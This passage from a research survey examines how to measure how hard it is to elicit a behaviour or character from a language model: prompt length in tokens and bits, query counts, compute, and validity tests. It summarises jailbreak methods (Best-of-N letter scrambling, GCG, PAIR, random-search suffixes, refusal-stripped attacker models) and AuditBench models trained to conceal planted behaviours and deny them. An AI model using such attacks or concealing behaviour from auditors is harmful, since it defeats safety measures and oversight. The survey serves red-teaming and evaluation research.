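Token count fails as a measure when a program may learn the prompt's embeddings. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) replace a system prompt with one learned vector and leave the model's weights unchanged. They train the vector on two objectives together. The first is for the model to reconstruct the original prompt from the vector, with a second learned vector serving as the instruction to do so. The second is for the model's predictions to match those it gives under the full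 prompt, as measured by the KL divergence.

One of their tests used system prompts for 95 characters, each prompt about 337 tokens long. GPT-4o compared each response with a reference response written by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's response.

| Model | No system prompt | Full prompt | One vector | Vector trained only to reproduce the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
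| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.7% | 47.6% | 46.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 52.2% |

Dong and colleagues report that one vector keeps about 98% of the full prompt's performance. This overstates the result on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 60.4% with no prompt. The full prompt added 8.9 percentage points, and the vector recovered 5.8 of them, or 65%. On the other three models, it recovered at least 97% of the gain. The claim that a vector can replace 3,000 tokens comes from a separate test on Harry Potter dialogue, where example conversations made up most of the prompt. That test measured how well the model predicted text, without a judge's rating of the character.

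The last column shows that a vector can store a description of a character without bringing out that character. A vector trained only to make the model recite the system prompt gave worse results than no prompt on all three Llama models.

Each of these 95 characters has a prompt length of one position, so length can't distinguish between them. The program can put as much detail as it needs into the vector. Some of the effort has also moved from the prompt to training. Dong and colleagues used 100 to 180 user questions for each vector and estimate that after about 481 uses, a vector has saved as much computation as its training required. Users also can't type such a vector, so the result doesn't show how easily someone might meet the character in a chat.

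### Counting bits instead of tokens

A natural repair is to measure the information in a prompt. Under a reference language model *m*, a prompt's length in bits is its negative log-probability:

*B(x)* = −log₂ *m(x)*

If all 128,000 tokens are equally likely, each one takes 17 bits, so a prompt of eight tokens carries at most about 136 bits. Ordinary text takes fewer bits per token because it is partly predictable. Thompson and colleagues report cross-entropies equivalent to 5.3 bits per token for ordinary text and 11.8 for their garbled prompt. The table applies these rates to different kinds of prompts.

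| Prompt | Tokens or vectors | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 8 | 43 |
| Garbled prompt | 8 | 94 |
| Any tokens, all equally likely | 8 | 136 |
| Ordinary character description | 337 | 1,800 |
| Learned vector of 4,096 numbers, 16 bits each | 1 | 65,536 |

Measured in bits, the learned vector no longer looks short. It takes up 65,536 bits of storage. The gap that Meyer and colleagues found between their bound and their measurements suggests that a model can use far fewer, but a vector can still hold much more than the 17 bits of a typed token. Bits also make it easier to compare models with different vocabularies. Bhargava and colleagues warn that token counts aren't directly comparable between Llama and Falcon, because one vocabulary is about twice the size of the other.

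Bits also have a direct link to rarity. Suppose a program draws prompts at random from *m* and gives each to the target, and write *A* for the overall probability that a response shows the character. If a known prompt *x* brings the character out in a share *w* of responses, that prompt alone contributes *m(x)* · *w* to the total, so

*A* ≥ *w* · 2^(−*B(x)*)

If a 43-bit prompt works half the time, *A* is therefore at least one in 18 trillion, whether or not the model is a mixture. The true value may be far higher, because other prompts may also work, and finding the shortest one does not show how many do. If a million others of the same length in bits work equally well, *A* is about a million times larger.

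Measuring prompt length in bits doesn't resolve the other objections. A famous name is still short, because common names are fairly probable text. The shortest prompt found still gives only an upper bound on the minimum length, and a search that minimises tokens may return gibberish that takes more bits than a longer, readable prompt. The search should therefore include bits in its objective, as a fluency penalty does.

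The result also depends on the reference model. Schwarzschild and colleagues rejected probability-based measures of memorisation partly because small changes to a model's weights can alter the probabilities. A developer can even rescale them without changing which token is most likely. The objection was to measuring outputs this way, but it applies equally to prompts if the target model supplies the probabilities. Using one separate, fixed reference model for every target avoids this problem, but the choice of reference still matters. A lighthouse keeper's vocabulary would take fewer bits under a reference trained mostly on novels than under one trained mostly on computer code.

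## Queries and compute as measures

A prompt's length, in tokens or bits, doesn't measure how much work it took to find the prompt. Suppose searches for two different characters each return an eight-token prompt, one after 50 queries and the other after 50,000. The second character may be much harder to reach, or its search may have chosen its attempts less effectively.

### Independent attempts

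The simplest search draws every prompt at random from the same source and ignores the results of earlier attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success:

*N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

With *p* = 10⁻⁴, this is about 30,000 attempts. The average search takes 1/*p* = 10,000 attempts. One search in 20 succeeds within about 500, and one in 20 takes more than 30,000, so a single search gives only a rough estimate of *p*.

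By the same formula, if *N* attempts all fail, *p* is probably below 3/*N*, because a higher rate would have produced a success at least 95% of the time. This limit applies only to prompts drawn from the same source. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 failed attempts, which take 3 million queries if testing each prompt for a character takes 100.

A researcher can reduce the effect of luck by continuing after the first success. If *k* of *M* attempts succeed and the attempts are in random order, the first success comes on average at position (*M* + 1)/(*k* + 1). Four successes in 9,999 attempts give an estimate of 2,000 attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this formula, but reports the median only over behaviours that appeared at least once, which excludes the hardest ones.

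The paper also warns that the attempts must differ. If a program sends the same prompt 10,000 times to a model that always picks its most probable token, it has effectively made one attempt. A low ratio of distinct responses to attempts reveals this problem. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the paper's main experiments.

### When a few prompts do most of the work

The formula uses a single success rate, but the rate can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the sycophantic adviser and the gloomy lighthouse keeper each appear in one response in 1,000, averaged over all the prompts a search might draw. Every prompt elicits the adviser at that rate, while one prompt in 1,000 elicits the lighthouse keeper every time and the rest never do.

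A search that sends each new prompt once takes 1,000 queries on average to see either character, but only the lighthouse keeper has a prompt that works reliably enough to pass a sensible success threshold. If the search instead sends one random prompt 1,000 times, it has a 63% chance of seeing the adviser and a 0.1% chance of seeing the lighthouse keeper. The average rate is the same for both characters, so it doesn't show these differences. Real behaviours often resemble the lighthouse keeper. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts most likely to elicit a behaviour to forecast how often it will appear in wider use.

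Averaging over characters causes a similar error. Suppose three characters have success rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is about 3.4%, so the formula gives 89 attempts for a 95% chance of success. After 89 attempts at each character, the search has almost certainly found the first, but it has only a 9% chance of having found the second and a 0.1% chance for the third. On average it finds 36% of the characters instead of the intended 95%.

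### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of success against the number of attempts. The program takes a harmful request, randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds typing errors, then sends the result to the target. It repeats this until a response passes the judge or it reaches *N* attempts. The experiments used 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts for each.

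Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the normal way. Best-of-N succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o it reached 89%. These models are now old, but the results still show that some requests were far harder than others. If every request had the same success rate per attempt, 41% after 100 attempts would imply more than 99% after 1,000, whereas the actual figure was 78% after 10,000.

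Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the share of requests that succeeded, *S*:

−log *S* = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

A curve through the two Claude figures has *b* ≈ 0.28 and predicts an 88% success rate after 100,000 attempts. In the paper's test of such forecasts, the law was fitted to the first 1,000 attempts and used to predict the success rate after 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

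Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the curve is not a clean power law. In this account, each request has a difficulty *E*, and a randomly altered copy succeeds with an average probability of about *e*^(−*E*). If difficulties follow a bell curve, the exponent slowly rises with *N*, and the remaining failures disappear faster than a fixed power law predicts. That would fit the forecasts that came out too low. Biroli used data on the first 100 attempts to predict success after 10,000 on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

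The spread of difficulties matters as much as the average. The table applies the 3/*p* formula to Biroli's estimates for two of the models. A "hard" request is two standard deviations more difficult than the median.

| Model | Attempts for a median request | Attempts for a hard request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 2,100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 250 |

Llama takes fewer attempts than the other model on the median request but about eight times as many on a hard one. How two models rank can therefore depend on whether a researcher reports the median or the hardest cases. Biroli adjusted the strength of the random alterations separately for each model, so these results can't be used to tell which model is more resistant overall.

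Like PAIR, Best-of-N succeeds once it gets a single harmful response, so its query counts would greatly underestimate the number needed to elicit a character. When Hughes and colleagues resent the successful prompts, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful.

Judging errors also affected the curves. Hughes and colleagues read every response the judge had passed and reclassified the false passes as failures. But the program had already stopped working on those requests, so the success rate on some models seemed to level off when more attempts might have raised it.

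### Searches that learn as they go

Biroli's account doesn't cover GCG or PAIR, because each attempt in these searches builds on earlier ones. The success rate changes during the search, so 3/*p* no longer gives the number of attempts needed. Suppose an attacker's first prompts succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but it learns enough to double its success rate after every ten. It has a 95% chance of success within about 114 attempts, instead of the 30,000 it would need without learning. If another attacker started at the same rate but kept rewording one bad idea, even 30,000 failures would reveal very little about the character, because they would all test nearly the same prompt.

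Learning which prompts to use can help even when the prompts are fixed. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested bandit algorithms, which use past results to learn which option to choose. In one experiment, the algorithms could use only the ten least effective prompts in a collection. Three of the algorithms succeeded about 50% of the time, averaged over 15 target models. A method that treated all the prompts alike succeeded about 20% of the time with the same prompts and targets.

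### Query budgets in conversations

In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (December 2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured success against the query budget for searches that can converse with the model over several turns. They studied three behaviours: a form of sycophancy (calling a correct answer a mistake because the user objects), ignoring a preference the user stated earlier, and producing a harmful string.

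The paper's method, EMBER, trains an investigator by reinforcement learning on the target's responses. The investigator writes one or two turns of the conversation. The table shows success rates calculated from the paper's results and averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Method | False admission of error | Ignored preference | Harmful string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark conversations | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
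| Untrained investigator | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Investigator trained on stored conversations | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% for EMBER with a few thousand queries. These figures match the averages from taking the better of the two versions for each model, so on the first behaviour they are slightly higher than a single version's average. On ignored preferences, the existing benchmark did better than EMBER on average, mainly because it worked well on the three smallest models.

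For the first behaviour, training made three passes over 73 conversations, with 32 attempts per conversation in each pass, or about 7,000 queries for the one-turn version. The final test used the same 73 conversations, so the result shows how well the method found weaknesses in them. That is a fair way to measure a search, but it doesn't show how well the method works on new conversations. Training on only one conversation still averaged about 30% success over the full set, so some of what the investigator learned carried over.

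The query count depended heavily on the investigator's instructions. In tests on one target, Mistral 7B, success on the first behaviour rose from below 10% to 40% when the instructions stated the goal, and to almost 80% when the investigator also had to name a strategy before writing each message. The target and the number of training steps stayed the same, so better instructions made the same behaviour look several times easier to elicit.

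It's also uncertain how much of this behaviour was sycophancy. The test looked for phrases such as "I made a mistake". Against Llama-3.1-8B, the one-turn investigator always ended up telling the model it was wrong and should admit it. In one published example, the model used such a phrase but mostly repeated its original answer. The number of queries therefore partly measures how hard it was to elicit a phrase.

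Writing more turns was generally a less efficient use of queries, because doubling the number of turns didn't double the success rate. So a character that needs a long conversation may look harder to reach partly because today's training methods handle long conversations badly.

### From queries to compute

Queries are a poor unit for comparing methods, since a PAIR query takes more compute than a GCG evaluation. Counting iterations has the same drawback. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit for successes that took more iterations. GCG's scores fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points under this rule, while those of a one-step method stayed the same. But according to the paper, an iteration of PAIR takes more compute than one of GCG, so two methods can receive the same discount after using different amounts of compute.

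Floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs, provide a more comparable unit. A standard approximation for a model with *P* parameters processing *T* tokens is:

- *forward pass* ≈ 2 · *P* · *T* operations
- *backward pass* ≈ 4 · *P* · *T* operations

A GCG search with Ho and colleagues' settings evaluates 51,200 candidates. If the target model has 8 billion parameters and each evaluation processes 200 tokens, including the question, the suffix and the target sentence, the search takes 51,200 × 200 × 2 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Computing gradients at each of the 100 steps adds about 0.6%. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that different assumptions about the compute needed for a backward pass changed GCG's total by about 1% for large models and 5% for very small ones.

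Researchers can't make this calculation for a commercial model whose size is secret, so they have to use queries or prices instead. Hughes and colleagues report that a Best-of-N run with 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9. Prices can change even when the model doesn't, so they are useful for budgeting but not for comparing results from different years.

Operation counts also leave out human work. A program may need very little compute because people spent months designing its instructions or testing templates. The search for the next character benefits from that work, but its operation count doesn't include it.

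### Sharing the cost of training

The same accounting problem arises with a trained investigator, where it is easier to quantify. Assume training takes one day on eight GPUs, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total is 8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations. The same eight GPUs could complete one of the GCG searches above in 51 seconds, so a day of training takes as much compute as about 1,700 searches.

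If running the trained investigator took no compute and it worked as well as GCG, training it would save compute overall after about 1,700 characters. The table shows the number of operations per character.

| Characters sought | Separate GCG searches | One trained investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,700 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

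The effort needed to reach the lighthouse keeper with the investigator falls by a factor of 10,000 between the first row and the last, although the character and the target are the same. Counting only the investigator's final queries would make the character look extremely easy to reach even in the first row.

In general, write *C*_train for the cost of training, *c* for the cost of a separate search and *u* for the cost of using the trained investigator once. Training pays off when the number of characters exceeds

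*n* = *C*_train / (*c* − *u*)

If *u* is at least as large as *c*, training never saves compute. The break-even point also depends on the task. Testing each GCG candidate on 20 questions multiplies *c* by 20, which would lower the break-even point to about 84 characters if training still took a day. But an investigator that must also pass on 20 questions would probably need longer training, which would raise the break-even point again.

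Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in queries. Their investigator trained on stored conversations needed 140,000 of them for each target, one or two orders of magnitude more data than EMBER used. But it could reuse what it learned for any behaviour, whereas EMBER needed new queries for each one. They suggest that training on stored conversations could become more efficient beyond about 100 behaviours, where it works out to 1,400 conversations per behaviour, although its success rates were much lower in their tests.

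### Compute and fluency on one scale

A search that returns gibberish can look better than one that returns readable prompts if the two are compared on compute alone. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) therefore count the total operations of each attack and also require its prompts to resemble real text.

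They measure fluency with a bigram model, a table of how often each token follows another in a large collection of web pages, books and code. For a window of *W* tokens, the perplexity is

*PPL* = (Π 1/*P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*ᵢ₋₁))^(1/(*W* − 1)), with the product taken over *i* from 2 to *W*

A higher perplexity means the text contains rarer pairs of tokens. Boreiko and colleagues check each prompt in windows of eight tokens and reject it if the perplexity reaches 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text stays below. The bigram table is the same for every target, and looking up a pair of tokens takes almost no compute.

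They then adapted five attacks to this limit and ran them on 300 harmful requests with ten open models. The most effective attack was a random search that puts the request inside a fixed template and changes tokens in a suffix, keeping a change only if it improves the objective. It succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 24% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. So readability alone doesn't explain why attacks that optimise tokens often beat attacks written by language models.

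In a further test on Llama-2-7B, Boreiko and colleagues replaced the bigram table with a filter that uses the target model's own perplexity. The random search succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but the median number of operations rose by a factor of about 4.5, from 5.2 × 10¹⁶ to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, because running the model-based filter on every candidate takes extra compute. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a defence gives a false sense of robustness. Someone who stopped both searches at 10¹⁷ operations could easily conclude that the second filter protected the model much better.

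### Stronger attackers

The choice of attacker model can affect the measured query count or compute as much as the search method does. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing to write prompts, then tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They used PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

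Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, generally succeeded more often, with a correlation above 0.84 between score and average success. The pattern is clearer than in the small comparisons by Chao and colleagues and by Morasso and colleagues, where weaker models sometimes did better. Removing refusals probably explains some of the difference, and averaging over many targets would hide individual exceptions.

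Panfilov and colleagues then modelled success as a function of the capability gap between attacker and target. Write logit(*z*) = log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), and let *A* and *M* be the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target as fractions. Their median curve is

logit(*success rate*) = 1.73 · (logit(*A*) − logit(*M*)) − 0.79

On this curve, an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against an equally capable target. The success rate is 65% if the attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro and the target 40%, and 10% if the scores are reversed. A character might therefore look harder to reach in a new model because the researcher kept using an older attacker.

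The curve does not fit every model. Llama-3-8B and three sizes of Llama-2 were much more resistant than their test scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. The choice of attack also shifted the curve, and TAP usually did best across large gaps. A more capable judge made little difference to whether any of 25 attempts succeeded, but it was better at picking the best prompt from them.

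These results come from harmful requests and may not hold for harmless characters. A more capable model may be better at resisting manipulation, but it may also be better at playing a role when prompted to. The capability gap could then matter less for eliciting a character than for overcoming a refusal, or even have the opposite effect.

### An upper bound that falls

A successful search sets an upper limit on the queries and compute needed to find a working prompt. Another method may need far less, as several experiments have shown on unchanged targets. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a prompt containing many invented examples of compliance, the number of attempts needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. Each prompt became much longer, however, so part of the saving in queries came from using more tokens.

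Gradient searches have improved too. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, changed GCG to explore many short paths and continue only the promising ones. They report higher success rates with less optimisation time. *Claudini* (2026) used automated research to develop new search algorithms and compared them with existing ones at the same budget of 10¹⁷ operations, a little less than the GCG search in the example above. It reports that the new algorithms are the best so far, and tests them on target strings and models not used in development. Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum is a more extreme case of improvement, since their investigators elicited behaviours that had resisted thousands of earlier attempts.

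There is therefore strong evidence that the queries and compute needed to find a working prompt depend on the search method. The minimum over all possible methods can't measure reachability either, because it is about the same for every reachable character: for each one, a trivial program could try a working prompt first and succeed at once. Query and compute counts are informative only if the researcher chooses the method without knowing which prompt works.

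### Comparisons under a fixed method

A measure that depends on the search method can still be useful for comparisons. If, with the same attacker, questions and threshold, a search takes 500 queries to reach the lighthouse keeper and 50,000 to reach the adviser, then the adviser is harder for that search to reach. It is more difficult to show that the same would hold for other searches.

Some evidence supports that step. Panfilov and colleagues found that, apart from the four early Llama models, capability accounted for most of the variation in how vulnerable target models were (*R*² = 0.83). A curve they fitted to one family of open models also roughly predicted attack success on several commercial models. Comparisons under a fixed set of attacks can therefore show regular differences between models.

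In Hughes and colleagues' results, the exponent *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied. If two models have the same *b*, their curves never cross, so the choice of budget doesn't change their ranking, and one needs a constant multiple of the other's attempts at every success rate. With *b* = 0.3, a model with twice the *a* needs about ten times as many attempts. Biroli's estimates have very different spreads, which suggests that the curves can cross.

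Changing the method is a bigger problem because it can reverse the ranking of models. Huang and colleagues' one-turn investigator elicited harmful strings from Qwen3-14B 96.0% of the time and from Mistral 7B 65.2% of the time. With two turns, the rates were 30.1% for Qwen3-14B and 66.0% for Mistral 7B. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate with both versions, so that part of the ranking is more convincing.

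Boreiko and colleagues' results show how this can affect a comparison between model versions. The table gives the success rates of three attacks under the same fluency limit.

| Target | GCG | Random search | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24% | 63% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8% | 80% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 96% | 3% |

The later versions are more resistant than the earlier ones to GCG, much less resistant to the random search, and almost unchanged against PAIR. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that the developer trained the later models to withstand gibberish, which would make GCG less effective without making the models harder to attack in other ways. A developer who tested only with GCG would have wrongly concluded that the models had become more resistant in general.

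All of these experiments compare models or attacks on harmful requests, and none ranks characters by the queries or compute needed to elicit them. A fixed search can plausibly separate a character that takes 500 queries from one that takes 50,000, because so large a gap is less likely to come from a quirk of the method. A difference between 500 and 1,000 queries is much less convincing, because even with independent attempts at the same success rate, the query counts of two searches for the same character would differ by at least a factor of two about two-thirds of the time.

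## Testing and reporting a reachability measure

Repeating a search gives a more precise estimate of its cost, but doesn't show that the cost measures how reachable the character is. Chouldechova and colleagues give an extreme example from safety testing. A researcher could define a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is a perfectly precise definition but gives results that have nothing to do with safety.

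If search effort measures how reachable a character is, it should pass three tests. First, different search methods should rank characters in roughly the same order. Second, the effort should fall when researchers plant a character more strongly in a model and rise when they weaken it. Third, characters that take less effort to elicit should appear more often in ordinary use.

### Agreement between search methods

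To test agreement, a researcher could choose 20 characters and search for each with GCG, an attacker model and a trained investigator, keeping the rubric, questions and threshold the same. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two of the resulting rankings agree. With *n* characters, and *d*ᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of character *i*, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

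Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If two methods rank five characters identically except for swapping the top two, ρ is 0.9.

The researcher should also run each method twice and correlate the two sets of results. If randomness in the search limits that correlation to 0.6, two methods that measure exactly the same thing will also correlate at only about 0.6.

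None of the experiments described so far applies this test to characters. The closest large experiment compares models instead. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to recover knowledge that training had suppressed in 65 versions of Llama-3-8B. Of their 11 methods, five supplied prompts (GCG and PAIR among them) and six altered the model's activations or weights. Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in how much knowledge the methods recovered, so the methods overlap a great deal. But this result doesn't show that one component would be enough, as it would need to be for a single reachability figure.

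Methods with similar algorithms tended to give similar results. Agreement between GCG and AutoPrompt, which both use gradients, would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between GCG and PAIR.

A smaller comparison gives less reason for confidence. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) ranks models by how well they resist attacks when used to run AI agents. Re-adapting the attacks to the same tasks produced a ranking that correlated with the original at 0.57. Because the list of models is short, about 10% of random rankings would correlate with the original at least as strongly.

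Changing the scoring rule can also change how results rank. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ranked nine attacks on 100 behaviours under two scoring rules. The mean rank correlation between the rules was 0.59 on Gemma 3 and 0.79 on Gemma 4. An attack could keep about the same average rank under both rules even though its rank on individual behaviours often changed. A test of agreement should therefore compare individual characters, since averages can hide disagreements.

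It would be even better to compare the amount of search needed with a measure that involves no searching. *SALMAN* (2025) ranks inputs by how stably a language model represents them. Inputs ranked as less stable took significantly fewer steps to attack with AutoDAN, another prompt search. Step counts can therefore correlate with a measure made without searching, at least for individual inputs. But rankings computed with other models, including the much older GPT-2, predicted attack success about equally well, so the rankings may reflect the input more than the target model.

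Search methods may also produce similar rankings only because they all use the same lenient judge and share its mistakes.

### Planted characters of known strength

A researcher who plants a character can control its strength. For example, they could fine-tune a model on sycophantic advice and then apply 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weight update, as Burzyński and colleagues did with compliance. The cost of the same search should fall at each step. If cost were unrelated to strength, the five versions would have only a 1 in 120 chance of coming out in the right order.

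This checks the measure for one character at a time. Half of the update might make the sycophantic adviser appear in most replies and the lighthouse keeper in none, so the percentage of the update applied can't be used to compare strength between characters. For that, the researcher needs a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the search, such as the share of ordinary replies that show the character.

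No experiment described so far applies this test to a character either. Che and colleagues had suitable model versions for a similar test on knowledge, since they saved eight at even intervals during training with each suppression method. But they measured how much knowledge fixed attacks recovered, not how much searching it took to reach a threshold.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to ground truth. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

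Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in Llama models in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They report in a blog post that, when asked, the models confessed to the behaviour in about 9% of tests after training on conversations and 51% after training on documents. They then trained the models to stop confessing, either on conversations edited to remove the confessions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or on good and bad examples together (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO). After KTO, the confession rates fell to about 1% and 2%, respectively. All 56 models still showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

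An investigating agent, powered by Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to work out what each model was hiding. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations with 16 runs per model. The table shows some of the results, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
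|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text without chat markers. In user sampling, it writes the user's message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's reply. With scaffolding, another model generates 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results. Without scaffolding, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. So with the same models and the same kind of access, better use of a tool raised success from about 35% to 58%.

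Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then with SFT, but 22.2% for those trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but did worse than ordinary chat on models trained with KTO. A researcher who planted one character with documents and another with conversations could therefore mistake a difference in training for a difference between the characters.

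Different searches of the same models can also disagree about which behaviour is easier to identify. In the benchmark, the agent using ordinary chat identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and deference to users in 41.

AuditBench still doesn't test a measure of search effort. The agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas a search for a character starts with a description. The agent also sometimes misinterpreted the evidence. For example, Petri's summaries directly described a model becoming more cheerful as conversations went on, but the agent classified this as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues also fixed the budget and didn't vary the strength of the planted behaviours. But they released the models and training data, so a researcher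 could train versions with weaker behaviours, give the agent a description of each behaviour and record how many queries it needs to elicit it.

Anyone testing the measure on models trained this way should check what else the training changed. An error in the first version of the KTO data taught some models to add an invented user message after their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data and repeated the experiments. A search could easily find prompts that trigger such a side effect instead of the character.

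### Characters that training has weakened

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues edited the weights of six models to make five personas hard to elicit: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Their method, Persona Contrastive Erasure (PACE), first derives the persona vector from 400 pairs of responses to the same questions. In each pair, one response shows the persona and the other shows a desirable counterpart, such as honest support instead of sycophancy.

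The edit changes the model's state just before it starts to answer. Write *s*_t for the projection onto the persona vector when the prompt asks for the persona, and *s*_c for the original model's projection when the prompt asks for the counterpart. Training minimises the average of

*L* = max(0, *s*_t − *s*_c + *m*) + λ · (1 − cos θ)

The first term pushes *s*_t down until it is at least a margin *m* below *s*_c. In the second term, θ is the angle between the two activations after removing the persona direction from both. Keeping this angle small helps the model give a sensible answer, and λ sets the second term's weight.

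The table shows forgetting scores for Llama-3.1-8B, where 100 means the judge detected no trace of the persona. The first two columns use 250 combinations of new instructions and new questions. The last column uses 50 questions and reports the worst of five attempts by an attacker model.

| Persona | Before editing | After editing | After editing, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
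| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100.0 | 91.5 |

The edit also worked well in five-turn conversations, where the lowest score for any persona was 86.5. When Li, Shi and colleagues translated the prompts for impoliteness into Chinese, French, Spanish and German, the edit scored 100 in every language. The same method worked less well on some other models. On Gemma-4-31B, where they trained only a small added set of weights, the score for sycophancy was only 52.8.

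The attack was weak by the standards of prompt search. The attacker wrote up to 200 tokens in total to go before and after each question. It had access to the target's earlier replies but not the judge's scores, and it stopped after five attempts, yet it still brought back some sycophancy. A score of 75.5 could mean that about 12 of the 50 questions drew fully sycophantic answers, or that nearly all of them drew faintly sycophantic ones. Part of the drop may come from taking the worst of five responses instead of judging one. Giving the model five ordinary rewordings of the request would separate that effect from the attacker's skill.

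Li, Shi and colleagues did not try gradient search or a trained investigator, and they ran the robustness tests on only one model, edited with one random seed. For impoliteness, all 250 attack attempts apparently failed, so this attacker's prompts probably succeed less than about 1.2% of the time. This is weak evidence about how often a better attacker would succeed, since Burzyński and colleagues' investigators often succeeded where thousands of earlier attempts had failed. The results therefore show that the personas became much harder to elicit with plain requests, but not that they became unreachable.

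Li, Shi and colleagues also leave open whether later fine-tuning would bring the personas back. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could largely undo the suppression of knowledge in every model that had remained generally useful. This suggests that training a model to suppress something can hide it without removing it. It doesn't show that a prompt could undo the suppression, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

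Researchers could use the edited models to test a cost measure. Li, Shi and colleagues tried 12 settings of *m* and λ for each persona on each of the three smaller models. On Gemma-4-12B, two of these settings gave forgetting scores of 59.2 and 77.9 for sycophancy. Running the same search on all 12 versions would show whether the search's cost rises as plain requests become less effective.

### Frequency in ordinary use

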